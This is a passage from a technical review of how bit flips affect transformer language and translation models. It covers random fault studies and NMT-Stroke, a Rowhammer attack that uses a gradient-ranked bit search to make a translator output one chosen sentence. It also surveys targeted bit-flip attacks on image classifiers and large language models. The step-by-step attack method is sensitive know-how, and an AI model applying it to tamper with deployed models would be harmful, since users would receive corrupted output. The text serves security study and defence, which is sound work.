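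LLMFI's faults were all inside the transformer blocks, not in the embedding matrix or the output layer. Wen and colleagues also tested these two, damaging the weights of their reasoning models one component at a time. Attention and feed-forward weights were the most sensitive. As the error rate rose from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ per bit, the maths answers changed from readable but faulty reasoning to broken tokens. The output layer was less sensitive, and the embedding matrix tolerated the highest error rates.

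Size accounts for some of this, because a larger component receives more flips at a given rate per bit, and feed-forward weights typically make up over 60% of these models. The program also looks up only the rows of the embedding matrix for tokens that occur in the text, so a flip in any other row has no effect.

Some translation models lack that protection. The original Transformer reuses its embedding matrix to compute the output scores, so every row is used at every step. If one number in a row becomes enormous, the corresponding token's score rises or falls sharply, depending on the vector the row is multiplied by. This may also explain why Wen and colleagues saw a mixture of language drift and premature termination after damaging the output layer at a rate of 10⁻⁷, since the favoured token could be a Chinese word or the end marker.

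### One bit in sixteen

The top exponent bit of a float16 number is bit 14, counting from 0, just below the sign. Huang and colleagues compared bit positions by injecting computation faults during prefill. Phi's accuracy on BoolQ was 62.79 with flips in bit 14 and ranged from 80.46 to 92.89 with flips in other positions. Phi scored only 84.00 without faults, and a random flip is unlikely to improve that by almost nine points, so the results for single positions must be noisy or contain a mistake. But the drop at bit 14 is much larger than at any other position, and it also appeared on ARC and in the other two models.

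If a flip is equally likely to hit any bit of a float16 weight, it has a 1 in 16 chance, or 6.25%, of hitting the top exponent bit. After eleven such flips in different weights, the chance that at least one has hit a top exponent bit is 1 − (15/16)¹¹, or just over half.

These rare hits account for nearly all of Phi's average loss on BoolQ during prefill. Flipping bit 14 lowered Phi's score by 21.21 points, which averages to 1.33 points over the 16 bit positions. Huang and colleagues measured a loss of 1.29 points for flips at random positions at the same stage, so the other 15 positions had almost no net effect.

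Even a flip in bit 14 does not always ruin the run. About a quarter of the flips in this bit did, assuming a ruined run always gives a wrong answer. The estimate rises to about six in ten if the damaged model was in effect guessing between yes and no.

Bit 14 receives one flip in 16, so flips there can lower the score by at most a sixteenth of its fault-free value. For Phi on BoolQ, that limit is 5.25 points, and computation faults at the first token lower the score by 4.65 points. So either nearly every bit-14 flip at the first token makes the answer wrong, or flips in other bits also lower the score.

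For generated text, other bits probably do matter. Memory faults at the first token lowered the HumanEval score by 5.01 points, nearly twice the limit of 2.65 points for that task. Losses from these faults also slightly exceeded the limits for the other programming task and one of the two maths tasks. Chance may explain part of this, because HumanEval is small and the other two differences were slight. But a wrong weight can affect hundreds of tokens in these tasks, and a modest error may be enough to change one of them. For a translator, which also generates text, 1 in 16 is therefore a better estimate of the chance of severe damage than of the chance of any damage.

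The maths tests by Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. Bit 14 was the most harmful position for both fluent wrong answers and garbage. Flips that hit only the mantissa never produced garbage.

### Number formats

Huang and colleagues ranked number formats by how well a model recovers from a bit flip, with quantised integers first, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on several tasks, including German-to-English translation, and found that float16 was the most resilient of the three floating-point formats and bfloat16 the least. Versions of the model that used 4-bit and 8-bit integers kept nearly all their accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

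A random bit flip is twice as likely to hit the exponent in bfloat16 as in float32, while float16's smaller range limits the damage. These comparisons are for a single flip. If memory has a fixed error rate per bit, a float32 model gets twice as many flips as the same model in bfloat16 but the same number in its exponents, so much of float32's advantage over bfloat16 should disappear.

In an earlier test on BERT, a model that analyses text but does not generate it, Gao, Su and colleagues also found one critical bit in each of the two formats they covered, float32 and float16 (*On the Dependability of Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers (BERT)*, 2024). Flipping that bit in a float32 weight often caused an overflow, after which the model gave the same answer whatever the input. Float16 weights did not overflow, but accuracy could still fall considerably.

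Flips in several bits of a bfloat16 number can be dangerous. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports experiments that flipped bits in the inputs of a GPU's matrix instructions during training of a model with 60 million weights. Flips in the top three exponent bits produced "not a number" values, and flips in the next two made the trained model measurably worse. Flips in the sign and mantissa bits made no noticeable difference. Errors can build up from step to step in training, so these five positions need not all be dangerous when a finished model runs.

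### The KV cache, experts and double flips

Bit flips in the KV cache did less damage than flips in the weights. Huang and colleagues found that cache flips lowered ARC scores by between 0.23 points for the DeepSeek model and 0.78 for Phi, while memory faults in the weights during prefill lowered the same two models' scores by 1.29 and 1.38. Keys and values were about equally sensitive.

Phi's accuracy seemed to depend heavily on which layer's cache contained the bit flips. It was 82.50% with flips in layer 8 and 73.33% with flips in layer 9. Huang and colleagues suggest that some layers store more important information about the context. However, if each test had only 120 questions, these scores would mean 99 and 88 correct answers, and chance could produce that gap.

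The evidence on mixture-of-experts models conflicts. Huang and colleagues compared Phi with a mixture-of-experts version that has 41.9 billion weights. Memory faults during prefill lowered the mixture-of-experts model's score by 0.66 points on ARC and 1.50 on BoolQ, compared with 1.38 and 2.33 for the ordinary model. The researchers attribute the smaller drops to idle experts, since the model used only 20–30% of its experts on these tasks and a bit flip in an unused expert has no effect. Computation faults did about equal damage to both models.

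Sun and colleagues found the opposite for multiple-choice questions, including ARC: their mixture-of-experts model was slightly more vulnerable than an ordinary one. A prompt has many tokens, so some are likely to pass through the damaged expert, and the error can then change which experts later layers select. On translation and question answering, the mixture-of-experts model did better, because most later tokens bypassed the damaged expert. The two experiments used different models and different numbers of flips, which may explain the conflict.

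Both comparisons measure the damage per fault. The larger Phi has eleven times as many weights as the smaller one, so at the same error rate per bit it would have eleven times as many flips. Even with half the damage from each flip, the total would be much higher.

Huang and colleagues also flipped two bits of the same weight in Phi. Averaged over all 13 tasks, accuracy was 65.54 without faults, 63.97 with one flip and 61.92 with two. The second flip more than doubled the total loss, from 1.57 points to 3.62, though they call the further drop slight. Doubling the chance of hitting the top exponent bit would explain most of the increase.

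### Faults in GPU instructions

LLMFI injects faults through software, so each one changes a weight, an intermediate result or the cache. On a chip, a bit flip can also change a memory address or another value that controls how the program runs. To include such faults, Chai, Liu and colleagues intercepted machine instructions in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*. They used a tool called NVBitFI to flip bits in registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values an instruction works on. They tested six models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

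A run counted as silently corrupted if even one output token differed from the fault-free run, and crashes were recorded separately. Across 4,000 runs per model with one to eight faults each, the share of runs that failed in either way rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight. This is close to the 85.9% expected if each of the eight faults independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, so the faults don't seem to reinforce one another.

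Most of these failures were crashes. In a separate series of 3,000 one-fault runs per model, Chai and colleagues observed 200 silent errors. If that is the total for all six models, as the error rates for single bit positions suggest, about 1.1% of faults caused a silent error. More than 90% of the crashes came from identifiable problems such as illegal memory addresses and invalid registers. Of the silent errors, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses, as when the GPU wrote a correct result to the wrong place in memory. Fault injection at LLMFI's level misses these address errors and nearly all of the crashes.

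In both studies, the most dangerous bit was the top exponent bit, which is bit 30 in a 32-bit register that holds a float32 number. Flips there caused silent errors in 23.4% of runs with GPT-2 and 24.2% with Llama 3.2, compared with under 1% for the low bits. In one case, a value of about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10³⁷. Crashes depended much less on the bit's position, because a flip almost anywhere in an address can make it invalid.

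Both studies also found weak points close to the output. Chai and colleagues calculated how often an error in a component's output led to a wrong final output. The rate was highest for the output layer, which LLMFI did not test, at over 18% in the smallest Qwen3 model. It was mostly 3–6% for attention and feed-forward steps, and generally below 2% for normalisation. Wen and colleagues rated the output layer as less sensitive than attention, but they set an error rate per bit and did not measure the damage per error.

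Studies disagree about which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found the early blocks safest, whereas Chai and colleagues found the first layer of the larger Llama 3.2 model the most vulnerable, with an error rate near 30%. In the larger GPT-2 model, the vulnerable layers included the first three and several later ones. Timing may explain part of the difference. Huang's faults in this test occurred only while the model computed its first token, but a fault in an early layer while the model processes the prompt can corrupt the keys and values of all later layers. The error counts are also small. If about 1.1% of runs had silent errors, 5,000 runs per model would yield only about 55 errors, spread over 12 to 36 layers.

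Chai and colleagues report that faults did more damage to language modelling and summarisation than to maths problems, while Sun and colleagues found the reverse when they compared generative tasks. Chai's result would matter for translation, which resembles summarisation more than maths. But Chai and colleagues used only one question or passage per task, because tracing every instruction is slow, so the difference may reflect those examples more than the tasks.

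### Faults that rewire the circuit

The one-in-sixteen estimate does not apply to damage in the arithmetic circuits. Some accelerators use FPGAs, chips whose circuits are set by a configuration memory. A flipped bit in this memory changes the circuit, which makes the same error until the configuration is reloaded. In *Robustness against Faults in Configuration Memories of FPGA-based LLMs*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues simulated such faults in the FlightLLM accelerator by fixing one output bit of one arithmetic unit at 0 or 1.

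About a third of the possible faults caused a significant loss of accuracy both in BERT, tested on recognising emotions in sentences, and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tested on classifying pictures. That share is well above 1 in 16, even though the units compute with integers, which have no exponent. Several of the highest bits are large enough to matter, and a faulty unit repeats its error in one matrix multiplication after another.

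The accelerator divides the rows of each result among three groups of units, and faults in the group that handles the first row did the most damage. BERT's classifier computes its answer from that row, just as a language model computes its first output token from the vector of the last prompt token.

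## Choosing bit flips that make a translator output a fixed sentence

Random faults usually leave a translation unchanged or obviously ruin it. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip could aim for a fluent sentence unrelated to the original, which is harder to spot. Cai and colleagues presented NMT-Stroke, a method for finding such flips, at a symposium on secure computer design in September 2021. They describe their work as the first investigation of hardware fault injection in modern neural machine translation. In their introductory example, a translator receives the German for "It is the best of times, it was the worst of times" and, after the flips, returns "Try again, fail again, Fail better". The damaged model should return that sentence for any other input too.

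In the attack scenario, the victim downloads a translation model from a trusted source such as Hugging Face, a website that hosts thousands of ready-made models, and runs it on a remote server. The attacker has the same public model, so knows every weight. The attacker can also use Rowhammer on the server's memory and has a map of its weak cells and a few test sentences. Nobody tampers with the training data or the downloaded file, so the model is sound until the attacker flips bits in memory while it runs.

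### One flipped bit in each kind of weight

Before choosing which bits to flip, Cai and colleagues tested the effect of single flips. They flipped one top exponent bit at a time in OPUS-MT's German-English model and scored its translations of 100 sentences. Without any flips, the model scored 25.69 BLEU.

| Weights containing the flipped bit | Average BLEU | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 25.49 | ± 2.35 |
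| Attention: key | 25.39 | ± 1.08 |
| Attention: value | 0.01 | 0 |
| Attention: output | 0.01 | 0 |
| Feed-forward: first matrix | 0.08 | ± 0.19 |
| Feed-forward: second matrix | 0.01 | 0 |
| Normalisation | 1.67 | ± 6.47 |
| Embedding matrix | 0.14 | ± 0.15 |

The query and key weights are safe because they affect only the proportions in which attention mixes the tokens' values, and softmax keeps those proportions between 0 and 1 however large the scores become. At worst, one attention head attends only to the wrong token, but its output is still a vector of ordinary size, and the other heads in the layer are unaffected. Softmax doesn't limit the effect of the value and output weights in this way, so an enormous number there carries directly into the token's vector.

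Zhu, Conde and colleagues (2024), in *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models*, flipped single bits in the float32 weights of OPUS-MT's Chinese-English model and found that such a number makes the following normalisation step overflow. This is probably because normalisation squares the entries of the vector to measure their spread. The square of 10³⁷ is 10⁷⁴, far above float32's limit of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the measured spread becomes infinite and dividing by it turns every entry into zero. The step then adds a bias, a list of 512 numbers fixed in training, so every token leaves the layer with that bias as its vector.

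If this happens in the encoder, all information about the source sentence is lost, and the model writes the same text for every input. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, a fault in the third encoder layer produced "I'd be my I" followed by a dash. If it happens in the decoder, later layers still receive the correct keys and values from the encoder, so the output varies with the input but is just as nonsensical. A fault in the fifth decoder layer produced the word "at" over and over. Such repetition is expected when a layer outputs the same vector at every step, because later layers then receive almost no information that distinguishes one step from the next.

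Cai and colleagues saw the same thing. The undamaged model translated one German sentence as "However, the source text makes barely any reference to this intense delivery." After one bit flip, it output "of of of of" and so on. They point out that this matters more for a translator than for an image classifier. A classifier's wrong label looks like any other label, but anyone reading a row of identical words would see that it isn't a translation.

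The large spread in the normalisation row suggests that each flip there either did no harm or reduced the score to zero. If about one flip in 15 did no harm, the average would be 1.7 and the spread 6.4, very close to the measured values. The low score for the embedding matrix fits a weakness of models that reuse this matrix to compute their output scores, since one enormous number in it can make the model pick the same token repeatedly.

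The robust query and key weights make up only about 9% of OPUS-MT, although Cai and colleagues write that they make up the bulk of the model. OPUS-MT has 18 attention steps, each with a query matrix and a key matrix of 512 × 512 numbers, which gives 9.4 million weights out of the 104 million that Cai and colleagues count. Going by their table, a random flip of a top exponent bit would therefore ruin this translator about 90% of the time. The comparable estimate for the float16 language model that Huang and colleagues tested was between 25% and 60%. The number format probably accounts for much of the difference, since the flip enlarges a small weight far less in float16 than in float32.

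The two groups disagree about the first feed-forward matrix. Zhu and colleagues report that GELU, the function applied after this matrix, reduces the effect of an error there, while Cai and colleagues found that the score collapsed to 0.08. GELU turns a very large negative number into zero but lets a very large positive one through, so it should stop only some of these errors. The disagreement remains unresolved because Zhu and colleagues give no separate score for this matrix in OPUS-MT.

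They agree about the bits other than the top exponent bit. Flipping these did not noticeably lower OPUS-MT's score, and Cai and colleagues say this held even for more than 10,000 random flips. NMT-Stroke flips only bits from this apparently harmless group.

### How the search ranks bits

The search needs a number that shows how far the model is from producing the chosen sentence. Cai and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure in training. For a target sentence of n tokens, with p₁ to pₙ for the probabilities that the model gives to the right token at each position, it is

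L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

L is 0 if the model assigns probability 1 to every token of the target. L is large when an undamaged translator is given an unrelated German sentence. The attacker wants bit flips that make L small for every input.

Trying out each possible flip would take too long. The smaller T5 model has 77 million weights, and even with only four permitted bits in each, the attacker would have to run the model 308 million times to choose one flip. The gradient offers a shortcut. It gives, for every weight at once, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes. If g is the gradient of a weight and Δw is the amount by which a flip would change the weight, then

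change in loss ≈ g × Δw

Both factors matter. A weight with a large gradient is useless if no flip moves it far, and a weight with a small gradient can be valuable if a flip moves it a long way. Suppose a weight of 0.05 has a gradient of −2, so that increasing it would lower the loss:

| Bit flipped | New weight | Δw | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.05 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.1 |
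| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.0125 | −0.0375 | +0.075 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.8 | +0.75 | −1.5 |

The last flip is by far the best of the four. These are also the only four bits in each weight that NMT-Stroke may flip. One round of the search goes as follows:

1. Run the sample sentences through the model and compute the loss and all the gradients.
2. In each layer, collect two groups of candidates, the weights with the largest gradients and the weights with the largest absolute values.
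3. For each candidate, find which of the four bits changes the weight most, and multiply that change by the gradient.
4. Flip the bit with the largest product in the layer, measure the actual loss, and flip the bit back.
5. After doing this for all layers, permanently flip the one bit that gave the lowest loss.

The next round starts from the damaged model and computes new gradients. The search stops when the model returns the chosen sentence often enough.

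The trial in step 4 is necessary because the gradient is reliable only for small changes to a weight, and a flip can make a large one. The trial also catches flips that raise the loss, which can still have a large product because Cai and colleagues define Δw as an absolute change. However, each round tries only one bit per layer. If the top-ranked bit turns out badly, a better bit further down the list can't be tried until a later round.

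Earlier attacks on image classifiers, such as the progressive bit search summarised in *BitFlipScope* (2025), also rank bits by gradient. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) ranks them by gradient times change to alter a language model's answers to chosen questions.

#### Why the top exponent bit is off limits

A top-exponent flip in a query or key weight does almost nothing, and in most other weights it produces nonsense from which further small flips cannot recover. Leaving that bit alone keeps every small weight small. In float32, the size of a number is

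(1 + mantissa) × 2^(stored exponent − 127)

where the mantissa is a fraction below 1. If the top exponent bit is 0, the stored exponent is at most 01111111, which is 127. The power of two is then at most 2⁰ = 1, and the whole number is below 2. Flipping the sign, a lower exponent bit or a mantissa bit leaves the top exponent bit at 0, so the result is below 2 as well. A weight that starts between −2 and 2 stays there after any number of such flips and can never move by as much as 4. The search can change such a weight noticeably without making a later normalisation step overflow.

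Cai and colleagues describe the weights as 64-bit numbers, with 11 exponent bits and an offset of 1,023. They don't explain this choice, and PyTorch, the software they used, normally stores weights in 32 bits. The same argument holds for the 64-bit format. The values in the table are also the same in both formats, because flipping one of the three lowest exponent bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2, 4 or 16 in either one.

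They chose the three lowest exponent bits because most of the higher bits, except the top one, are already 1, and flipping one of these to 0 would shrink the weight to almost nothing. In the 64-bit format, this pattern holds for every weight with a magnitude between 0.008 and 2.

T5 is different because some of its weights are in the hundreds. Flipping the sign of a weight of 300 changes it by 600, and flipping the third-lowest exponent bit turns 5 into 80. Some of these weights have modest gradients, and a search by gradient alone would miss them, so the search includes a second group of candidates chosen by size.

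Large weights also make T5 more sensitive to random faults. When Zhu and colleagues used a T5 model to summarise news articles, flips from 0 to 1 in any of the top five exponent bits visibly damaged the output. Float32 has eight exponent bits, so these five are the ones that NMT-Stroke avoids. In one example, a single top-exponent flip in the encoder made T5 return a fixed text that began "iReporter.com: What's New in New York City?" whatever article it received. A hurried reader might take this for a headline. One flip can therefore produce something close to a readable fixed output by accident, but NMT-Stroke needs many more because the attacker wants a particular sentence.

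### How many flips it took

Cai and colleagues attacked six combinations of model and language pair, using 3,000 sentences from the test set of WMT14, a standard translation collection. They picked one English sentence at random as the target and translated it for the models that write German or French. They measured success with the exact match rate:

exact match rate = 100 × (outputs identical to the chosen sentence) / (all outputs)

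They also computed BLEU with the attacker's sentence as the reference, so a high score here means a successful attack. They counted an attack as a success if the exact match rate was above 90% and BLEU was above 85.

In a second series, they allowed only flips that Rowhammer could plausibly cause, according to a map of weak cells in real memory. The table gives the number of flips in both series, with the exact match rate and the BLEU score in brackets.

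| Model | Weights | Languages | Target length in tokens | Flips, any position | Flips, Rowhammer positions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 77 million | English to German | 14 | 43 (98.81%, 96.11) | 77 (94.91%, 91.76) |
| T5-small | 77 million | English to French | 21 | 79 (96.80%, 87.40) | 93 (97.30%, 85.49) |
| T5-base | 248 million | English to German | 14 | 58 (98.99%, 92.58) | 63 (98.18%, 86.12) |
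| T5-base | 248 million | English to French | 21 | 39 (98.21%, 88.24) | 48 (91.31%, 87.38) |
| OPUS-MT | 104 million | German to English | 16 | 57 (98.78%, 89.59) | 80 (97.00%, 86.04) |
| OPUS-MT | 106 million | French to English | 16 | 76 (91.98%, 95.76) | 66 (91.82%, 90.18) |

All the attacks passed both thresholds. They took between 39 and 79 flips without the Rowhammer constraint and between 48 and 93 with it. The paper's text gives the upper end of the second range as 80, which seems to leave out the French test on T5-small.

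The German-English result shows how much the choice of bits matters. More than 10,000 random flips outside the top exponent bits left OPUS-MT's translations about as good as before, but 57 chosen flips, also outside those bits, replaced nearly all the translations with a single sentence.

In most rows, the BLEU score is lower than the exact match rate, even though an output identical to the reference scores 100. A few very long failed outputs would explain this, since BLEU pools the words of all outputs. In the unconstrained German test on T5-base, about 1% of outputs did not match. If none of their words were right, they would have to average about eight times the target's length to lower the score to 92.58. The attacked models probably sometimes repeated text endlessly, as models with random faults do.

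#### Why a constraint can help

Cai and colleagues say that the constraint slightly increases the number of bit flips. Over the six tests, the total rose from 352 to 427, or by about a fifth. The number rose by four fifths for T5-small translating into German, but fell from 76 to 66 for OPUS-MT translating from French.

Adding the constraint should be unable to lower the count if the search finds the smallest possible number of flips. Any set of flips that satisfies the constraint is also available without it, so the unconstrained minimum for that model is 66 or less. But the search takes whichever trial flip looks best at each step and never reverses it, so a poor early choice can make extra flips necessary later. The counts in the table are therefore upper limits on the minimum, and a better search could probably succeed with fewer flips.

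Cai and colleagues traced this case to the normalisation layers, where the unconstrained search had made several flips. They suspect that too many flips there send the loss in a wrong direction. They also found that these layers contain most of the vulnerable bits but less than 0.05% of the weights, and they suggest that future chips could check such weights more strictly. Checking so few weights would add little overhead, but protecting them alone would probably not stop the attack, because the constrained search spread its flips over other parts of the model and still succeeded, in this case with fewer flips.

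#### Other targets and longer sentences

Results for one target sentence per language may not hold for others, so Cai and colleagues tried 100 different targets of 15 tokens each. The attack succeeded on all of them, with 22 to 131 flips for T5-small, 17 to 103 for T5-base and 57 to 171 for OPUS-MT. The exact match rate averaged 93.22%. T5-base needed no more flips than T5-small, although it has over three times as many weights, so a larger model is not necessarily harder to attack.

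Length made a larger difference than content.

| Length of the chosen sentence | Flips, T5-small (English to German) | Flips, OPUS-MT (German to English) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 26 | 33 |
| 20 tokens | 43 | 124 |
| 30 tokens (32 for OPUS-MT) | 190 | 291 |
| 40 tokens | 332 | thresholds not reached with 400 |

When the target for T5-small grew from 10 to 40 tokens, the number of flips grew nearly 13-fold. Part of the reason is that an exact match requires every token to be right. Assume for simplicity that the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. To reproduce a 10-token sentence 90% of the time, it can then miss each token in about 1% of cases. For a 40-token sentence, the limit is about 0.26%, so the attacker has to control four times as many tokens with about a quarter of the error rate on each.

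### The same sentence for every input

NMT-Stroke's output can pass as normal only if the reader looks at one sentence. Repeated sentences can reveal the attack, just as repeated words revealed a single random flip. Translation software commonly splits a document into sentences and translates them separately, so a page of German would come back as one English sentence repeated throughout. A user who enters one sentence and gets a puzzling translation is likely to try another, which will produce the same translation.

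Cai and colleagues aim for changes that are "imperceptible to human judges", but they did not ask any people to judge the output. Their measures show that the model reproduces the chosen sentence, which is fluent because a person wrote it, but not that a reader would accept it as a translation of the source text. Someone who knows the subject of the original would often see that the sentence doesn't match it, even without knowing the source language.

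Automatic checks would also detect the attack easily. If an operator ran an ordinary test set through the damaged model and compared the outputs with the correct translations, the score would be near zero. Even a program that only checked for identical outputs from different inputs would detect it. The attack could do its harm between checks, when somebody needs a single translation, such as that of a short message, and acts on it at once.

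The requirement that the attacker know every weight is easier to meet. T5 and OPUS-MT are public, and Cai and colleagues argue that most users leave such models unchanged because training is expensive. If a user trains the model further on their own texts, its weights change, and flips computed for the public version might have a different effect. Storing the model in another format also causes problems for the attacker, because an 8-bit version has no exponent bits to flip, and even a change from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers moves each bit to a different place in memory.

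### A map of weak cells from another machine

Cai and colleagues ran the translation models on an Nvidia P100 GPU and changed their weights in software, without a physical attack. To find weak memory cells, they hammered the DDR3 memory, an older type, in a separate desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-3770 processor. They recorded which cells flipped and in which direction, and used the record to restrict the search.

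The restriction is that a bit can be flipped only if a weak cell occupies the same position within a memory page. Operating systems manage memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes (32,768 bits). An attacker with the right techniques can influence which physical page holds a given piece of the model, but cannot move a weight within its page. To flip bit 20,000 of a page of weights, the attacker has to get those weights placed in a physical page whose cell 20,000 is weak. When no weak cell had a suitable position, the search went on to the next candidate bit.

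Figures from a similar machine show roughly how restrictive this is. Guo and colleagues counted about 5.5 million weak cells on a computer with the same processor and 8 gigabytes of DDR3 memory. Half flipped from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. If the count covers the whole memory and the cells are spread evenly, about 80 of its two million pages can flip a given position in a given direction. One flip per page is therefore feasible almost anywhere in the model. Two given flips in the same page are usually impossible, because the chance that even one page in the machine has both weak cells is about 1 in 300.

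This fits what Cai and colleagues observed. The scale and bias of one normalisation layer in OPUS-MT are 1,024 numbers, which fill one page in float32 and two in 64-bit format. Several good flips in such a layer therefore fall into the same one or two pages. The constrained search could not find a row of memory with all the necessary weak cells, so it had to look for bits in different pages.

The attack model therefore uses realistic positions for the flips, but it leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. They would need to get dozens of pages of weights into particular physical pages. Hammering could also flip other weak cells. On the machine that Guo and colleagues examined, an average page had two or three weak cells, so the attacker would have to choose pages whose remaining weak cells would do no harm if they flipped. One unplanned flip in a top exponent bit would probably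 turn the chosen sentence into repeated words. Cai and colleagues do not report what the translator produces if only some of the planned flips succeed.

The hardware does not match the scenario either. A program that runs a model on a GPU copies the weights into the GPU's memory, and flipping bits in the computer's main memory after that has no effect on the copy. The modelled attack therefore suits a translator that runs on a CPU, which is practical for models of this size, or one whose weights are corrupted before the program copies them to the GPU. The victim's server is also likely to have ECC, which the i7-3770, a desktop processor, doesn't support. With ECC, the attacker would have to defeat the error correction in every word that holds a chosen bit.

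Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) call attacks that need tens or hundreds of flips infeasible. In the paper itself, *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, they use the milder phrase "highly difficult in practice" for flipping several bits at the same time. They have a reason to stress the difficulty, since their own attack, on image classifiers, needs only one flip. Researchers have flipped several chosen weights in real memory while attacking other kinds of model, but nobody has shown that 48 to 93 flips can all succeed in the memory of a running translator.

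Fan Yao, one of the four researchers behind NMT-Stroke, makes a similar distinction in *Understanding and Taming Deterministic Model Bit Flip Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, a summary of the wider research project. In it, Yao and Fan describe a 2020 Rowhammer attack on other machine-learning models as "end-to-end". They list the translation study as the first memory fault attack on neural machine translation, but do not call it end-to-end.

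### Later attacks on translators

NMT-Stroke seems to have no published replication, by the same laboratory or anyone else. The University of Central Florida's project page lists six publications up to 2022, of which only NMT-Stroke is about translation. The closest to a replication is the study by Zhu and colleagues, which confirms, with another language pair and in float32, that only the top exponent bit is dangerous in OPUS-MT and that query and key weights tolerate even that flip. But Zhu and colleagues studied random faults and did not search for flips that produce a chosen sentence. The main result, that a few dozen flips can make a translator return a fixed sentence, rests on one study with two families of models.

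Guo and colleagues describe their attack as the first to use bit flips to make a large language model give chosen answers to chosen questions. In their tests, the model still answered many other questions correctly, so the attack avoids the most obvious weakness of NMT-Stroke. They tested question answering, reading comprehension and maths, but not translation. A comparable attack on a translator would change its translation of one particular sentence and leave the rest alone, which would be much harder to notice.

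Other researchers have produced similar effects by changing the input text instead of the model. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) slightly alter a sentence so that a word of their choice appears in its translation. They succeeded with more than 75% of sentences, and the altered sentences stayed similar to the originals. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, adding one word between two sentences makes the translator leave out the second, and the text still reads naturally in the source language.

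These attacks require no access to the victim's memory, and a test of the model would find nothing wrong. However, the attacker must write or edit the text that the victim wants to translate. With bit flips, the attacker could interfere with translations of text written by other people, if the flips can be made to work on a real machine.

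## Targeted bit flips in image classifiers and large language models

Researchers were choosing bit flips to break image classifiers several years before NMT-Stroke applied the idea to translators, and they have since turned to large language models. Nearly all of these studies flip the bits in software. In most of them, the goal is only to make the model useless, which takes far fewer flips than NMT-Stroke's goal of making it write a chosen sentence.

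### Single flips in image classifiers

Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers with float32 weights, ranging from a handwritten-digit classifier with about 20,000 weights to VGG16, which has 138 million and sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For the eight digit classifiers, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. Doing the same for VGG16 would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet models they flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 weights.

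They called a weight vulnerable if flipping a single bit in it reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Most of the models also had at least one weight in which a flip removed over 90% of the accuracy.

The vulnerable share is close to half because most of these networks set negative intermediate results to zero. A flip that makes a negative weight enormous usually produces a huge negative number, which the next step removes, but the huge positive number from an enlarged positive weight is kept. When Hong and colleagues gave one digit classifier a function that lets negative numbers through, the vulnerable share rose to 99%. Negative results from a translator's value and output weights aren't zeroed either, which fits the finding that flipping the top exponent bit in nearly any of those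 weights ruins the translation.

Hong and colleagues also looked for flips that make a classifier mistake one particular image for a chosen class while keeping at least 95% of its overall accuracy. These were much rarer than flips that damage the model as a whole. In the basic digit classifier, which has only ten possible answers, flipping a bit in any of 141 of the 21,840 weights could turn a certain 4 into a 6, and this was one of the easier pairs. Nearly 80 times as many weights, 10,972, could cause general damage.

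Their Rowhammer experiments were simulations based on a record of weak cells in 12 memory setups.

### Thirteen flips in an 8-bit classifier

Quantised networks looked much safer. When Hong and colleagues reduced the precision of a digit classifier's weights, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 50% to 1–2%. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, found that 100 random bit flips lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an 18-layer ImageNet classifier, by less than one percentage point.

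They then chose the flips with progressive bit search, which works much like the later search in NMT-Stroke, except that it keeps the flip that raises the loss most. The attacker needs all the weights and a few hundred sample images, but not the training data. The table gives the median number of flips, over five trials, that brought each model's accuracy below 0.2%, where guessing would score 0.1%.

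| Classifier, 8-bit weights | Bits in the weights | Accuracy before | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

The larger ResNets needed no more flips than the smallest one. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, networks with 4-bit and 6-bit weights were about as easy to ruin as those with 8-bit weights, and most needed fewer than 20 flips. Rakin and colleagues made all the flips in software.

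A classifier is an easier target than a translator because it makes one choice from a fixed list. To make an ImageNet classifier fail, an attacker only has to make any one of the 999 wrong labels score higher than the right one. Forcing a particular label requires raising only that label's score above the others. To force a particular 14-token sentence from a translator with a vocabulary of 37,000, the attacker has to make the chosen token score highest at each of 14 steps, and there are about 10⁶⁴ possible sequences of that length. *SilentStriker*, a 2025 paper on attacking large language models, likewise gives variable output length and the vast number of possible outputs as the main difficulties in defining a goal for the search.

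NMT-Stroke needed 39 to 79 bit flips when it could choose any position, compared with 11 to 17 here. The difference in number formats makes the gap look smaller than it is. With floating-point weights, flipping a single top exponent bit would usually have wrecked the same translators.

### Three flips in a language model

Progressive bit search recalculates the gradients after every flip, which takes too much time and memory for a model with billions of weights. *AttentionBreaker* replaces most of this work with GenBFA, an evolutionary search that starts from a set of sensitive weights and narrows it down. Like progressive bit search, it requires the attacker to have access to the model's weights.

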